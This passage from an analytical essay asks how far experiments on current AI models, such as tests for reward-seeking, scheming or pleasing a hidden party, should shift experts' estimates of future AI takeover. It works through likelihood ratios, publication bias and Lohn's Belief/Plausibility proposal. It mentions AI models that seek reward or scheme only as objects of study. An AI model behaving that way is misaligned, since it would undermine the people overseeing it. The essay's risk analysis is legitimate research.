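Both people accept the same likelihood ratios here, so any test result moves them in the same direction and leaves the concerned participant's odds at about 208 times the sceptic's. A demonstration of C would probably move sceptics very little, even those who say they want demonstrations.

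Repeating the test doesn't help much. Suppose a more realistic test detects C 90% of the time when it is present and reports it by mistake 10% of the time when it is absent. One positive result multiplies the odds of L by 1.48 and two multiply them by 1.59, but no number of positive results can take the multiplier above 1.6. To see why, let *a* be the probability of the whole set of results if C is present, and *b* their probability if it is absent. The likelihood ratio for L is then

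(0.8*a* + 0.2*b*) / (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*)

This is a weighted average of 1.6 and 0.4, so it always lies between them. Someone who starts at even odds will be wrong about L at least 35% of the time, even after a million tests of C.

Tests of different traits can provide more evidence. Three traits with the same probabilities as C, each independent of the others once we know whether L is true, could together multiply the odds by about 4.1 and raise a 20% credence to 51%. But traits that come from the same kind of training, as reward-seeking and taking shortcuts may, are unlikely to be independent.

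The dispute about transfer is largely about the figures 0.8 and 0.5. If C is equally likely whether or not L is true, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view of tests on weak systems, even a perfect test of C leaves the probability of L unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to think that a dangerous system would almost certainly have visibly flawed predecessors. If C has a probability of 0.95 given L and 0.5 otherwise, its absence divides the odds of L by ten, which lowers a probability of 20% to 2.4%. Another test of C cannot show which figures are right, because they describe the connection between current models and later ones. Researchers could check whether traits persist from one generation of models to the next, but only in generations too weak to take over.

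### Who chooses the tests

Like the doctors in the bandit model, researchers who test AI models get results over many rounds, and their beliefs affect which results they get. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory in 2023 and later helped test it. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the AI safety community, supported the study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

Belief can matter even after an experiment has begun. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding no reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the set-up was poor. A team that doubted the effect might have given up sooner. But a team that keeps adjusting an experiment until it finds what it expects can fool itself. To guard against this, Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained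 to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party.

Some of the bandit results therefore apply to C. A community could stop testing C too early, as the doctors dropped drug Y. If there is time for many more tests, sparser links or money for unpopular work could help prevent this. But the limit on proxy tests still applies to L. In the example, a community that wrongly stopped testing C would keep a credence of 20% when it should have moved to 29% or 9%.

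Lock-in is also less likely here than in the doctors' case, because published results reach sceptics too and a single outside laboratory can resume a test that others have dropped.

Sceptics may see a biased selection of results, however. Suppose 20 laboratories test for a trait that does not exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one has an alarming result to publish is 64%, so a reader who hears only that somebody found the trait learns very little. The low rates in *Instrumental Choices* and *SysAdmin* show that some undramatic results get published.

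Summerfield and colleagues warn that research on scheming could repeat the mistakes of attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The experiments of 2026 partly address this criticism because they compare matched conditions over hundreds or thousands of runs. But researchers still lack a theory of how much each result should change anyone's view of the future danger.

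### One probability or three numbers

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that people who know so little about a danger should not express their view as a single probability. Lohn imagines a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two figures is due to ignorance of the hidden sides. Someone judging only by the visible sides might instead give a single probability of 1/3.

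An expert on AI risk could likewise divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An estimate of 25% could come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. An expert who gives the first set of numbers claims to know everything relevant except how chance will turn out, while one who gives the second claims to know almost nothing.

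Lohn points out that the two sides of the adversarial collaboration might even have the same Belief in catastrophe.

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

With these invented numbers, they would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for such numbers, so Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. This would suit proxy tests well, because people can be nearly certain about C and still know very little about L.

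One difficulty is combining the opinions of different experts. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, and grants that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. For experts who have read the same articles, and so are not independent, Lohn suggests a third method that works more like averaging.

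A defender of probabilities could also reply that probabilities can express ignorance if people also say how far new evidence would change them. Two people may both put L at 20%, but one would move to 29% or 9% depending on what they learned about C, while the other would stay at 20%.

Lohn's proposal is also hard to use for decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10, so it is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 10%. The expert who claims to know almost nothing has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. The 10% threshold lies between these values, so a policymaker would need another rule to decide whether to take the precaution.
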